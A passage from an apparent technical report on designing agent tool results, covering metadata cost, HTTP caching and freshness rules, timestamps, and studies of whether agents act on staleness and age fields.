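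The low price depends on caching. In a simulation with near-ideal caching, Kumar and Pandey found that the cache served 98.6% of input tokens, and that ignoring caching overstated the cost of a run about sevenfold. Real caches expire, for example when an agent waits for a person to reply. A harness can also invalidate part of its cache by editing old results, because the provider then has to reprocess everything after the edit. When an earlier stock figure becomes invalid, adding a new message is therefore cheaper than rewriting the old one.

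The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the average size of a result explained only 4%. This is partly because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs. Results were also already short, with a median of 118 to 286 tokens, so trimming them further saves little. A 60-token block of metadata would make a result of that length a fifth to a half longer. If metadata does harm, it is more likely to do so by distracting the model than by raising the cost of the run.

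### What extra text does to accuracy

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) found that extra text could lower accuracy sharply. The researchers asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real JSON results from services such as hotel booking and product search. As results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large. The researchers then removed everything the answer did not depend on, which shortened the average result from 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. No real tool could match this, because the trimming program was built from the code that computed the right answer. The program removed both surplus records and surplus fields, so the gain is an upper limit for removing both.

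Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Blank space also reduced accuracy, though unevenly. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 and Gemini gained 6.2. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points and GPT-4o lost 1.0.

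Newer models are steadier on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. The averages hid changes on individual questions, which the researchers measured by asking each question 20 times with the filler and 20 times without. If Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question i, and N is the number of questions, their instability score is

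(1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|.

If one question gains 20 points and another loses 20, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. After correction for chance, GPT-5.5's instability ranged from 1.4 to 4.9 points across the benchmarks. On the tenth of questions where scores fell most, it lost 4.3 to 12.2 points on average, and GPT-5.4 lost up to 26.2. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a designer can't predict them from the question alone. Instability tended to grow with the length of the filler, and more reasoning partly reduced it.

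Results are mixed for agents that take many steps. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared prompts containing only the relevant tool descriptions with prompts containing 128 descriptions, most of them irrelevant. With 128 descriptions, average accuracy was 2.3 points lower when models called tools in JSON and 5.5 points higher when they called them through code, but each condition had only 31 tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested chains of 2 to 32 steps. Padding the context lowered success at every length, but success declined with the number of steps at about the same rate with or without padding. Compressing the context made the decline steeper.

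*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for compression. Its GPT-5-based agent entered hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software. At each step, the software's tools returned 500 to 3,000 tokens of form contents, navigation paths and other system details.

| What the agent kept | Bills completed | Tokens for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|
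| All earlier results | 71.0% | 1,481,000 |
| The last five results | 79.0% | 535,000 |
| The last five, and a summary of older ones | 91.6% | 553,000 |

Much of what the harness discarded was out of date, because each new view of the form replaced the one before, so the gain may come from removing old values as well as from shortening the text. When each step depends on earlier ones, the same pruning could delete something the agent still needs, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

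None of these experiments added ordinary status or count fields to otherwise unchanged results. One 60-token metadata block is far smaller than most of the material they added, but 100 blocks total 6,000 tokens. That is not far below the 10,000 tokens that changed some of GPT-5.5's answers but not its average. For a current model, a modest block probably has little effect on average accuracy but may still change an occasional answer.

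Confusing field names may do more harm than extra length. Some of the errors that Kate and colleagues examined by hand arose because a result had several fields with similar meanings, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy". An agent could make the same mistake with a stock result containing "units: 37" and "total: 52" by reading 52 as the number of kettles. Renaming "total" to "total_shelves" adds about one token and removes the ambiguity.

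### Paying for fewer fields

Anthropic suggests giving tools a "response_format" argument that lets the agent choose between "concise" and "detailed" results. In its Slack example, the detailed result uses 206 tokens and the concise one 72. The concise result contains only the text of the conversation, while the detailed one also includes the thread, channel and user identifiers the agent needs to reply.

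This works for identifiers because the agent knows in advance whether it plans to reply. It can't know in advance that a result will be partial, so a fault warning has to appear in both formats.

Designers have three other ways to save tokens. The table gives the estimated cost of each over 100 calls at the prices above, assuming that five results, spread evenly through the run, have a fault.

| Method | Tokens | Cost |
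|---|---|---|
| Full block on every result | 60 each time | 3.6 cents |
| Full block only when something is wrong | 60, five times | 0.2 cents |
| One plain sentence only when something is wrong | 15, five times | Under 0.1 cents |
| A reference on every result, with details on request | 10 each time | 0.6 cents, plus about half a cent per request |

A sentence such as "Perth did not reply, so this total covers Glasgow only" gives the model the necessary information in few tokens. Code can check a field more easily than a sentence, so the harness can keep the full metadata block for its own checks and pass only the sentence to the model.

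Providing details only on request can save tokens, but agents may not ask for them. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that replaced old tool results with short stubs and offered a tool to bring back the originals. In 36 of 64 settings, no agent used that tool. It was mostly the smallest model that used it, and only when its context window was very small. The success rate was higher with the tool than with stubs alone in 15 of 32 matched comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in three.

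Petrova and colleagues likewise found no requests for the rest of a long result. By contrast, the newest models in the reservation experiment always opened a second record when a count showed that one existed. This may be because the count gave them a specific reason to look, whereas a stub shows only that something was once there. So the tool should always report that there is a problem and leave only the details, such as the error log from Perth's server, for a later request.

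### When no warning could mean no check

If a tool shows metadata only when something is wrong, the agent can't tell why a warning is missing. The result may have passed every check, but the tool may also have no checks, the check may have crashed, or the harness may have cut off the warning. Treating a missing warning as "no fault" is a closed-world assumption, which holds only if the tool reports every fault of the kind in question.

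Sehgal and colleagues saw this happen between the parts of their own system, where the agent split its investigation among helpers that were supposed to pass their findings to a final stage. Of 554 helpers, 98 passed on nothing, and the final stage could not distinguish a helper that had found nothing from one that had failed to report.

A designer could state in the tool's description that a result without a warning has passed all checks. This uses few tokens because the description appears only once in the conversation, but the agent can't tell from it whether the checks ran on a particular call. Agents may also overlook the statement, as most of the earlier agents overlooked the search limit in the reservation experiment.

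A short marker on every result solves more of the problem. At five tokens per result it costs about 0.3 cents over 100 calls, less than a tenth of the price of full blocks. SWE-agent's message for commands that succeed without printing anything is a marker of this kind. For the stock tool, it could take these forms:

| Marker | What the agent may assume | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| checks: all passed | No known fault in the things the tool checks | Use the result |
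| checks: Perth missing | The figure covers Glasgow only | Retry Perth, or give a minimum |
| checks: not run | Nothing about faults | Check another way before promising kettles |
| No marker | Nothing about faults | The same |

The last row keeps the scheme safe if the marker is lost. The tool's description should list which checks "all passed" covers, since a tool that checks only for missing warehouses can report it even when the data is old. As with completeness flags, code has to compute the marker on each call instead of copying it from a template.

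## Timestamps, age and expiry: the model of web caching

An inventory count can include every warehouse and still be hours old. A timestamp can show this only if it records when the data was produced. The time of the tool call is the easiest for a tool to record, but it doesn't show how old the data is.

### Four times in one result

If a clerk counted the kettles before opening and the tool answered at 14:00 from the copy saved at 06:10, four different points in time apply to that number.

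| Event | Time | What the time tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk counted the shelves | 05:30 | When the number was true of the shelves |
| The stock database recorded the count | 05:50 | When the database first held the number |
| A cache stored a copy of the database | 06:10 | When the copy last matched the database for certain |
| The tool fetched the copy | 14:00 | When the harness received the number |

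The as-of time is 06:10, because the copy would include a sale recorded at 06:05 but not one recorded at 06:15. A tool that returns only "fetched_at: 14:00" makes the figure look seconds old.

The first two times matter when someone corrects a record. If the clerk revises the 05:30 count at 09:00, there are two kettle counts for 05:30, the one the database held at 08:00 and the one it holds now. A bitemporal database keeps both, so an investigator can later see what data was available to an agent when it made a promise.

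Bike-share operators publish two of these times separately. In GBFS, a standard format for data about shared bikes, a feed shows what the publisher knew at the "last_updated" time, while "last_reported" is when a station last contacted the operator. If a station loses its connection at 09:00, a feed published at 14:00 can have a last_updated time of 14:00 and a last_reported time of 09:00. A rider would need the last_reported time to know that the bikes may be gone. The sample file in GBFS's *get started* includes both times and a time to live of zero, so an app should fetch the file again at each use. Details that rarely change go in separate files, which apps can keep for longer.

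### How a web cache works out age

A web cache stores a server's replies and reuses them to save time and network traffic. The rules for reuse are in the internet standard *HTTP Caching*, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke. A stored reply is fresh if

freshness lifetime > current age.

The origin server, which produced the reply, normally sets its lifetime. The header "max-age=600" allows 600 seconds, while an "Expires" header gives a clock time. If the server sets neither, the cache may estimate a lifetime, typically 10% of the time since the data last changed. If an inventory count had not changed for ten days, a cache could reuse it for another day, even though one large order could sell out the item in minutes.

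Age is the time since the origin server generated the reply or last confirmed it. A cache can estimate it in two ways when a reply arrives. It can subtract the time in the reply's "Date" header, which records when the server wrote the message, from its own clock. It can also take the number of seconds in the "Age" header, which any earlier cache should have added, and add the time its own request took. The cautious method uses the larger estimate and then adds the time the reply spends in the cache:

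current age = max(arrival − Date, Age + request time) + time in cache.

Suppose the stock service writes a reply at 14:00:01 with a lifetime of 600 seconds. Cache A fetches it from the service, and cache B later fetches it from A.

| Step | Cache A | Cache B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its request | 14:00:00 | 14:05:00 |
| Receives the reply | 14:00:02 | 14:05:02 |
| Age from the Date header | 1 second | 301 seconds |
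| Age from the Age header | 0 + 2 = 2 seconds | 301 + 2 = 303 seconds |
| Starting age | 2 seconds | 303 seconds |

When the tool sends B a request at 14:08:02, the reply has been stored there for 180 seconds, so its calculated age is 483 seconds and it is still fresh. Its true age is 481 seconds; the method slightly overestimates because each cache counts its whole round trip. At 14:09:59 the age reaches 600 seconds, and B can no longer reuse the reply without a check. If B had started counting from zero, it would have kept reusing the reply until 14:15:02, and the tool could have received a figure that was 15 minutes old, despite the 10-minute limit.

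These calculations would not reveal the use of the 06:10 copy. If the stock service used that copy to write its reply at 14:00:01, the Date and Age headers would be the same, even though the figure would be almost eight hours old. HTTP measures the age of the message, so the service has to supply the as-of time of the data.

The Age header can also be missing. Fielding and colleagues require a cache to add it whenever it reuses a reply without checking with the server, but they warn that a missing header doesn't prove that anyone contacted the server. Some software hasn't followed the rule closely. Nakamura's *Cache* (2024), a proposed patch for the nginx family of web servers, would add the standard's calculation.

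### Checking for changes without resending the data

When a reply is no longer fresh, a cache can check with the server whether the data has changed. The server attaches a validator to each reply for this purpose. One common validator is the ETag, a label for a particular version, such as a revision number or a hash (a short code computed from the content). The cache sends the ETag back, and if it still matches, the server returns "304 Not Modified" without resending the data. The age then restarts from zero. The other common validator is "Last-Modified", the time of the latest change.

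The wider HTTP standard, reproduced in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, distinguishes strong validators, which change whenever the data change, from weak ones, which may not. In its example, a weather report's readings change every second, and the server can give similar readings the same weak validator so that caches don't discard a report over a trivial change. But the server decides which changes are trivial, and an agent with a more exacting task may need to know about a change that the server ignored.

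Last-Modified can mislead an agent in two ways. When a reply has several parts, the header usually gives the time of the most recent change to any of them. If Glasgow's figure changed at 13:58 and Perth's feed stopped at 06:10, the combined reply would carry 13:58. A tool should instead return an as-of time for each warehouse, or the oldest of those times. An old Last-Modified time could also mean either that nobody has bought a kettle since or that the feed has failed.

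Validation reaches only as far as the origin server. A stock service that reads from the 06:10 copy will answer "not modified" all afternoon.

On the open web, validators save less work than they were designed to. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) describe a cache they built for systems that answer questions from web searches. They sent conditional requests for 53 live pages and received only six "not modified" replies. They attribute this to servers that ignore the validator, though a full reply is also correct when a page has changed.

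Many changes to a page are irrelevant to the question. Mansoor and colleagues used a small language model to assess 396 cases in which a page had changed within a day. It classified the change as making the stored answer wrong in 34.3% of them, ranging from 4.5% for historical facts to 67.0% for subjects such as traffic and weather. A tool designer who controls the source can avoid false alarms by computing the ETag only from the fields the agent uses. The same ETag can serve as the precondition for a later reservation.

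### Serving old data on purpose

A cache may serve a stale reply only if it cannot reach the server, or if the server or client has allowed it. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines two such permissions. The first, "stale-while-revalidate", deals with slow servers. If a reply has a lifetime of 600 seconds and a "stale-while-revalidate" value of 30, the cache can still return it at once for 30 seconds after it expires, while checking for a new one in the background.

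The second, "stale-if-error", applies when the server fails. In Nottingham's example, the lifetime is 600 seconds and the extra allowance is 1,200. After 900 seconds the cache tries to check its copy and receives a server error, so it returns the old reply with the success code 200 and "Age: 900". It forwards the error only when the age passes 1,800 seconds.

Serving a stale copy when the server fails works well for a news page but can hide the failure from an agent. If a stock service crashes, the cached response can still carry a success status code, with the only sign of trouble in a header that the agent won't see if its wrapper passes on just the body. For data that an agent needs before a purchase or reservation, the server can send "must-revalidate", which makes the cache return an error when it can't check a stale copy. The standard reserves this directive for cases where a failed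 check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently never happens.

### The Warning header

HTTP once had a "Warning" header for marking old replies. Nottingham intended stale replies to carry it as well as an Age header, although the sample reply in that document has only the Age. According to http.dev, a reference site, its code 110 meant "Response is Stale", 111 meant "Revalidation Failed" and 113 meant "Heuristic Expiration".

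Warnings could go out of date. A cache was supposed to delete a freshness warning after a successful check, but caches built for HTTP/1.0 stored every warning and never deleted them. *rfc2616 sec13*, part of an earlier HTTP standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, therefore required warnings sent to those caches to carry their own date, so that newer software would not treat an old warning as current.

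Fielding and colleagues made the Warning header obsolete, explaining that software seldom generated it or showed it to users and that much of its information was available in other fields, such as Age. The rest was only advisory. In the IETF mailing-list thread *Communicating Warning Information in HTTP APIs*, Nottingham also objected that the software between client and server did not use or implement it consistently.

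The second reason is weaker for agents. A program can reliably compare an age with a lifetime, but a model given the raw headers must know what they mean and do the arithmetic. Age also doesn't show whether a check failed or the cache was allowed to skip it. A tool can work out in code whether a result is stale and why, then tell the model in words, such as "Stale: the stock service did not answer at 14:00, so these figures are from 06:10." The first reason applies to any warning field, which is useless unless the tool sets it on every affected call and the harness passes it to the model.

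### How old is too old

A freshness lifetime is the provider's guess about when the data will change, made without knowing how the agent will use the data. HTTP lets a client set its own age limit by sending a max-age with the request, but caches may ignore it. A tool could offer a similar argument, such as "at most five minutes old", and return an error if it can't comply. To choose a sensible limit, the agent needs to know how quickly the data change.

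Mansoor and colleagues describe that speed with a half-life h, the time after which there is an even chance that a page has changed. After time t, the chance of a change is

1 − 2^(−t/h).

If a task can tolerate a chance p, the oldest acceptable copy has age

t = h × log₂(1 / (1 − p)).

They fitted the half-lives below to pages they fetched repeatedly over a week. The other columns follow from the formula.

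| Subject of the question | Half-life | Oldest copy at 10% risk | Oldest copy at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical facts | 22 days | 3.3 days | 7.7 hours |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 2.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 2.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 27 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

The acceptable age of the same data differs about tenfold between the two risk columns, so no single expiry time suits both tasks. These limits are stricter than many questions require, because the half-lives count every change to a page.

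In a simulation a day after the first fetch, a cache that kept results for a full half-life relied on changed pages in 23.1% of reuses. With the risk formula, the rate was 3.3%, and both versions avoided at least 98% of searches. The formula still sets an expiry time. With the researchers' settings, a finished answer expires after about a tenth of its half-life. Keeping a page for a full half-life means accepting a 50% chance that it has changed, so much of the improvement may come from choosing an acceptable risk first.

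The fitted rates also transferred poorly. On a separate set of questions about sport, finance and current events, the same method reused stored answers about a quarter of the time, and 16.3% of those answers were wrong because they were old. Providers should measure how quickly their own data change.

When tools don't supply an expiry time, a cache has to estimate one. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a cache between the model and its tools, because over 40% of calls in one set of movie-recommendation tasks were repeats. A language model suggests a lifetime for each call, with defaults of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for computed results and 3,600 for static knowledge. Commands, such as sending a message, get a lifetime of zero. If the language model that sets lifetimes mistook a stock lookup for static knowledge, the agent could receive an hour-old figure without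 the stock tool running. Such a cache therefore has to label each result with its age and let the agent request a new copy.

For the kettles, the tool could return these fields:

```json
{
  "units": 37,
  "as_of": "2026-12-04T06:10:00Z",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-04T14:00:00Z",
  "age_minutes": 470,
  "expires": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
  "expected_change": "falls by about 5 an hour from 09:00"
}
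```

An agent that knew only the expiry time would reject this figure for every purpose. If it also knows the expected change, it can estimate that customers have bought about 25 kettles since 09:00, leaving about 12. It should refetch before promising 30 kettles, but one is probably available, and a report on the morning's opening stock can use the 37. The expiry time is still useful to the harness, which can compare it with the clock without interpreting a sentence.

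### Clocks and the current time

Timestamps from different machines are comparable only if their clocks agree. The IETF's *Date Requests* (2022), an expired draft, notes that computers on the internet often disagree about the time even though synchronization services exist. If the stock server's clock runs ten minutes fast, its figures look ten minutes newer than they are. The Age header mostly avoids this problem because each cache measures a duration on its own clock and adds it to the total.

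A duration, however, goes out of date as a conversation continues. "Age: 1 minute" is no longer true three hours later, whereas "as of 14:00" remains correct. Tools should return both a duration and a timestamp, and the timestamp should include its time zone, since 06:10 in another country could be hours away from 06:10 in Scotland.

The model also needs the current time. HTTP requires a cache without a clock to check with the server before every reuse. A model that has only an as-of time has the same problem, because it can't determine whether 06:10 was a minute ago or last week.

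A running clock in the system prompt would undo the savings from prefix caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) describes an emerging practice of keeping the system prompt stable and treating tool calls as the changing part. The harness can follow this practice by adding the current time to each new tool result, as "retrieved_at" does here. It should also timestamp the user's messages, because if the customer takes three hours to reply "Yes, order them", the latest tool result will still give the time as 14:00.

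## Whether agents act on timestamps and age fields

A timestamp prevents a mistake only if the agent sees it, compares it with the current time and acts differently as a result. An agent that reads "as of 06:10" at 14:00 may still promise 30 kettles. Four recent studies cover different parts of this process, and their results vary with how much of the comparison the model has to do itself.

### When people would check again

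Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied what happens when a user pauses and then asks another question. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. GPT-4o wrote most of the text. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation that differ only in the length of the last pause.

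| Speed of change | Example | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Airline baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These are average pauses. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 cases with a clear preference, so the models faced the easier decisions. People wanted a tool call in 1,112 of these cases and a direct answer in 1,904.

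The researchers tested 18 models with and without a timestamp on every message. They scored each model by

½ × (share of calls when people wanted one + share of direct answers when they did not).

Random guessing scores 50%. The rate of wanted calls minus the rate of needless ones is twice the score minus 100 points. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, a difference of about 10 points. That difference can only reflect the subject and wording of the conversation, because the three versions are identical without timestamps. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%, so the difference was at most 30 points.

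Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, even when people wanted a direct answer. The timestamps therefore partly prompted models to check more in general, much like the vague note that other reservations might match.

When Cheng and colleagues added the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few gained one to four points, so difficulty with subtraction doesn't explain the low scores. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and any word about time in only 9% to 16%. Models called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were similar, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough substitute for age.

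Reminding the models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool again helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most others. Training worked better. The researchers trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 scenarios. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, so they had learned something more general than the right answer for each subject.

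All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The timestamps recorded when each message arrived, not when its data was current.

Capability also mattered in an older experiment, *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which had agents fill in missing words in scientific abstracts using a web search limited to certain dates. The date limit affected stronger models less. When agents had to choose among search tools covering different years, telling them to reason step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's similarity to the original text from 0.783 to 0.859 for papers from 2015, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.794 to 0.607.

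### A genuine result in the wrong task

Agent systems store tool results in caches, queues and checkpoints, and a fault can also deliver a result to a task where it doesn't apply. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReplayBench, a benchmark that deliberately creates such faults. In one example, an agent checks order 1837, the unaltered result then appears in a separate task to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

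ReplayBench has 19 scenarios, including email, payments and file sharing. It gives the agent a genuine result that is about a different object from the one in its task, predates a change in conditions, has already been acted on, or arrives out of order. A separate program then checks whether the agent left a wrong change in the simulated system.

The main test used results about the wrong object. It covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios, usually with 10 trials of each combination. The mean error rate was 64.9%.

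| Model | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.7% |

The choice of framework mattered far less, with averages between 60.7% and 68.6%.

These rates depend on a permissive instruction. In the email scenario, the user tells the agent to verify one attachment but adds that if the check is still in progress and the session already shows an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". The misplaced approval fits that permission. A stricter instruction would probably produce fewer errors, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, since Claude Opus 5 almost always avoided the error under the same conditions.

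A model that notices when a result concerns the wrong object may still miss that a result is outdated. In the file-sharing scenario, Qwen3.8-Max made no errors in the main test when an approval was for another file. When the approval was for the right file but no longer valid, it shared the file every time. Of the 24 combinations of eight models and three frameworks, 22 failed every trial with an outdated approval.

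### The age-field experiment

Zhi and colleagues also tested whether fields about age would help. They used GPT-5.5, one framework and the file-sharing scenario, with an approval for the wrong file. The approval carried three extra fields: a description of its age, a label for its validity period, and a version number. In half the conditions, the harness removed these fields before the model saw the result. Each cell gives the number of trials that ended in a wrong change.

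| Age of the approval | Fields hidden | Fields shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Intermediate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very stale | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The drop from 10 errors to 6 is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the results this unevenly. There were four correct refusals in 20 trials, and the probability that all four would fall in the group with visible fields is

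C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043.

Including the equally uneven result in the opposite direction doubles this probability to about 0.09. With 30 trials in each group, the same 40-point drop would have given a probability of about 0.0001.

Another reason for caution is that errors can change by three or four in ten without any change to the fields. Apparently the same set-up, with a fresh approval and no age fields, produced 7 errors in 10 trials in the main test, 26 in 30 in a longer run, and 10 in 10 here.

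Even if the effect is real, the model may not have used a timestamp. The age field contained the value "high_stale", which already labelled the approval as stale, so the model had nothing to compare with the clock. All three fields appeared or disappeared together. The approval was also for the wrong file, so the agent should have rejected it even when it was fresh. A better test would use an approval for the right file and change only its age.

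Stating validity directly had a clearer effect. When the file's state changed but the approval still appeared valid, GPT-5.5 made the wrong change in all 10 trials. When the model also learned that the authorization had been revoked, it made the wrong change in only 2 of 10 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0007). A revocation rules out the action, whereas an old approval may still be valid. In one of the two failures, the model's reply didn't mention the revocation.

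### A check that does not depend on the model

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to a gate, a check in code that can block an action. Each object had a counter that increased whenever someone revoked an approval, completed an action or cancelled one. The gate allowed a change only if the counter value attached to the result matched the object's current value.

With this check, GPT-5.5 made no wrong changes in any of the five combinations of scenario and fault tested. The model still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the check blocked it. Two other checks, a single-use ticket for each action and a match between each result and its call, also prevented every error. A simpler check that the result concerned the right object did not stop the agent from repeating an action on that object.

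None of the three successful checks blocked a legitimate action, but in those trials the agent always got a fresh result first, and nothing changed before it acted. On a busy record, the counter could rise between almost every read and write. If each kettle sale raised the counter for the whole of Scotland, the gate would refuse many reservations that the remaining stock could cover. The designer could instead have the stock service check that 30 kettles are left at the moment of reservation.

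A counter has an advantage over an age limit because it can detect a change, provided that every relevant change raises it. Age is only useful for estimating the chance of a change. An approval from last week may still be valid, and someone may have already revoked one from a minute ago.

### Choosing between dated versions

Sometimes the agent has both the old value and the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests this case with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. If an agent's memory holds both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", a search for Sagan's current team matches the two statements about equally well. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53.0% of the time.

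Murshed gave two models a chosen set of statements, with and without the year of each, and asked for the current value. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Statements shown | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Current, then old | 31.4% | 92.5% | 59.2% | 93.8% |
| Old, then current | 85.0% | 97.0% | 63.7% | 97.2% |
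| Old only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the statements conflicted, the dates helped both models a lot. Without dates, Qwen tended to answer with whichever statement came last, so reordering the statements changed its accuracy by more than 50 points. GLM was less sensitive to order but still did much worse with two undated versions than with one. When there was no conflict, the dates lowered Qwen's accuracy by about four points.

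The last row is the closest to the kettle case, where the agent has one old figure and no newer one beside it. Dates made no difference in that row, but the test could hardly have detected a difference. The models had no tool to call, and the score counted only answers containing the current value, so a model that warned that its information was old would have scored the same as one that confidently gave the old team. *StaleBench* therefore shows that dates help a model choose between versions, but it does not show that they make a model look for a newer one.

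Sorting search results by date before the model reads them can lower its accuracy. A rule that put the newer of the top two results first raised the share of searches with the current statement at the top from 46.4% to 92.5%. But without visible dates, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, because the old statement now came later in the text. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five results, accuracy with the sorting rule rose to 70.3%. Showing the dates without reversing the order raised it to 95.7%. A tool that sorts its results by date should also print the dates.

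### Where timestamp rules fail

The sorting rule also worked much less well on facts that had changed more than once. It put the current statement first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of those with three or more. The rule looked at just two search results, and the newest version was often not among them. A tool that sorts correctly by date can still return an old value if its search misses the new one.

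Every rule also relies on some record of time. Murshed shuffled either the timestamps or the statements' arrival order and measured how often the current statement came first.

| Rule | Normal | Timestamps shuffled | Arrival order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort search results by timestamp | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Keep the version that arrived last | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Keep the version with the later timestamp | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

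With no rule, the figure was 46.4%, so each rule lost nearly all its benefit when its own signal failed. An agent can easily encounter the fault in the last column. If a delayed reply from 06:10 arrives after a current one, a memory that keeps the latest arrival will replace the current figure with the old one. Keeping the version with the later as-of time avoids this if the clocks are reliable.

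Some systems record which facts are out of date but don't use that record when ranking search results. Graphiti, an open-source memory system for agents, marks a fact as invalid when a newer statement contradicts it, but its default search returns valid and invalid facts together. In a test on 150 facts, this search ranked the current version first 34.7% of the time. Sorting the same results to put valid facts first, Murshed raised that rate to 83.3% and the reading model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

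The age of a whole cache is a poor substitute for a timestamp on each record. *ChurnBench* (2026), a simulation of a company's changing records, was designed to test whether answers grow staler as the cache ages. It found that the cache's age never reached the part of the system that retrieved data. Staleness depended on how often the cache refreshed each item compared with how fast that item changed. The paper recommends recording a refresh time for each item.

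### Fresh when read, wrong when used

Even an accurate as-of time describes only the data the agent read. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces works that will cut off the restaurant's power from 19:50. No timestamp on the original search could have shown that the choice, which was right at 13:05, would be wrong by dinner time.

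They distinguish six times: when someone wrote the evidence, when anyone last verified it, when the model decided, the last moment to change the decision, when the action happens, and when its outcome is known. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds at the time of the action is

e^(−λ × age when the model decides) × e^(−λ × wait before the action).

Fetching new data can raise the first factor to 1 but has no effect on the second, which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling. For example, if an agent reads a live price with a half-life of three hours and orders three hours later, the chance that the price still holds is 50%. If the price was already three hours old when the agent read it, the chance is 25%.

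The researchers tested five models on fictional decisions about things like restaurants and journeys. When a model had perfect information at the start and received no later news, accuracy was 36.0% to 50.0%, depending on the set of decisions. By design, these figures equal the share of decisions that needed no change, because the model started with the best option and had no reason to revisit it.

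Once the relevant news arrived, models switched in 91% to 100% of the cases where it made their original choice wrong, in a set of 128 decisions. The weaker models, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B, also switched when the news did not apply at the time of the planned activity. When a disruption would end before the activity, both abandoned the plan every time. When it would start after the activity, Ministral 8B still always abandoned the plan, and Qwen3-235B kept it in only 31% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the plan in all of these cases, though there were only 16 of each kind.

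Code can do part of that check. In a different set of 75 decisions, a filter removed news about changes that would begin after the activity had ended. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol already scored 97.3% and 98.7%, and the filter changed neither score.

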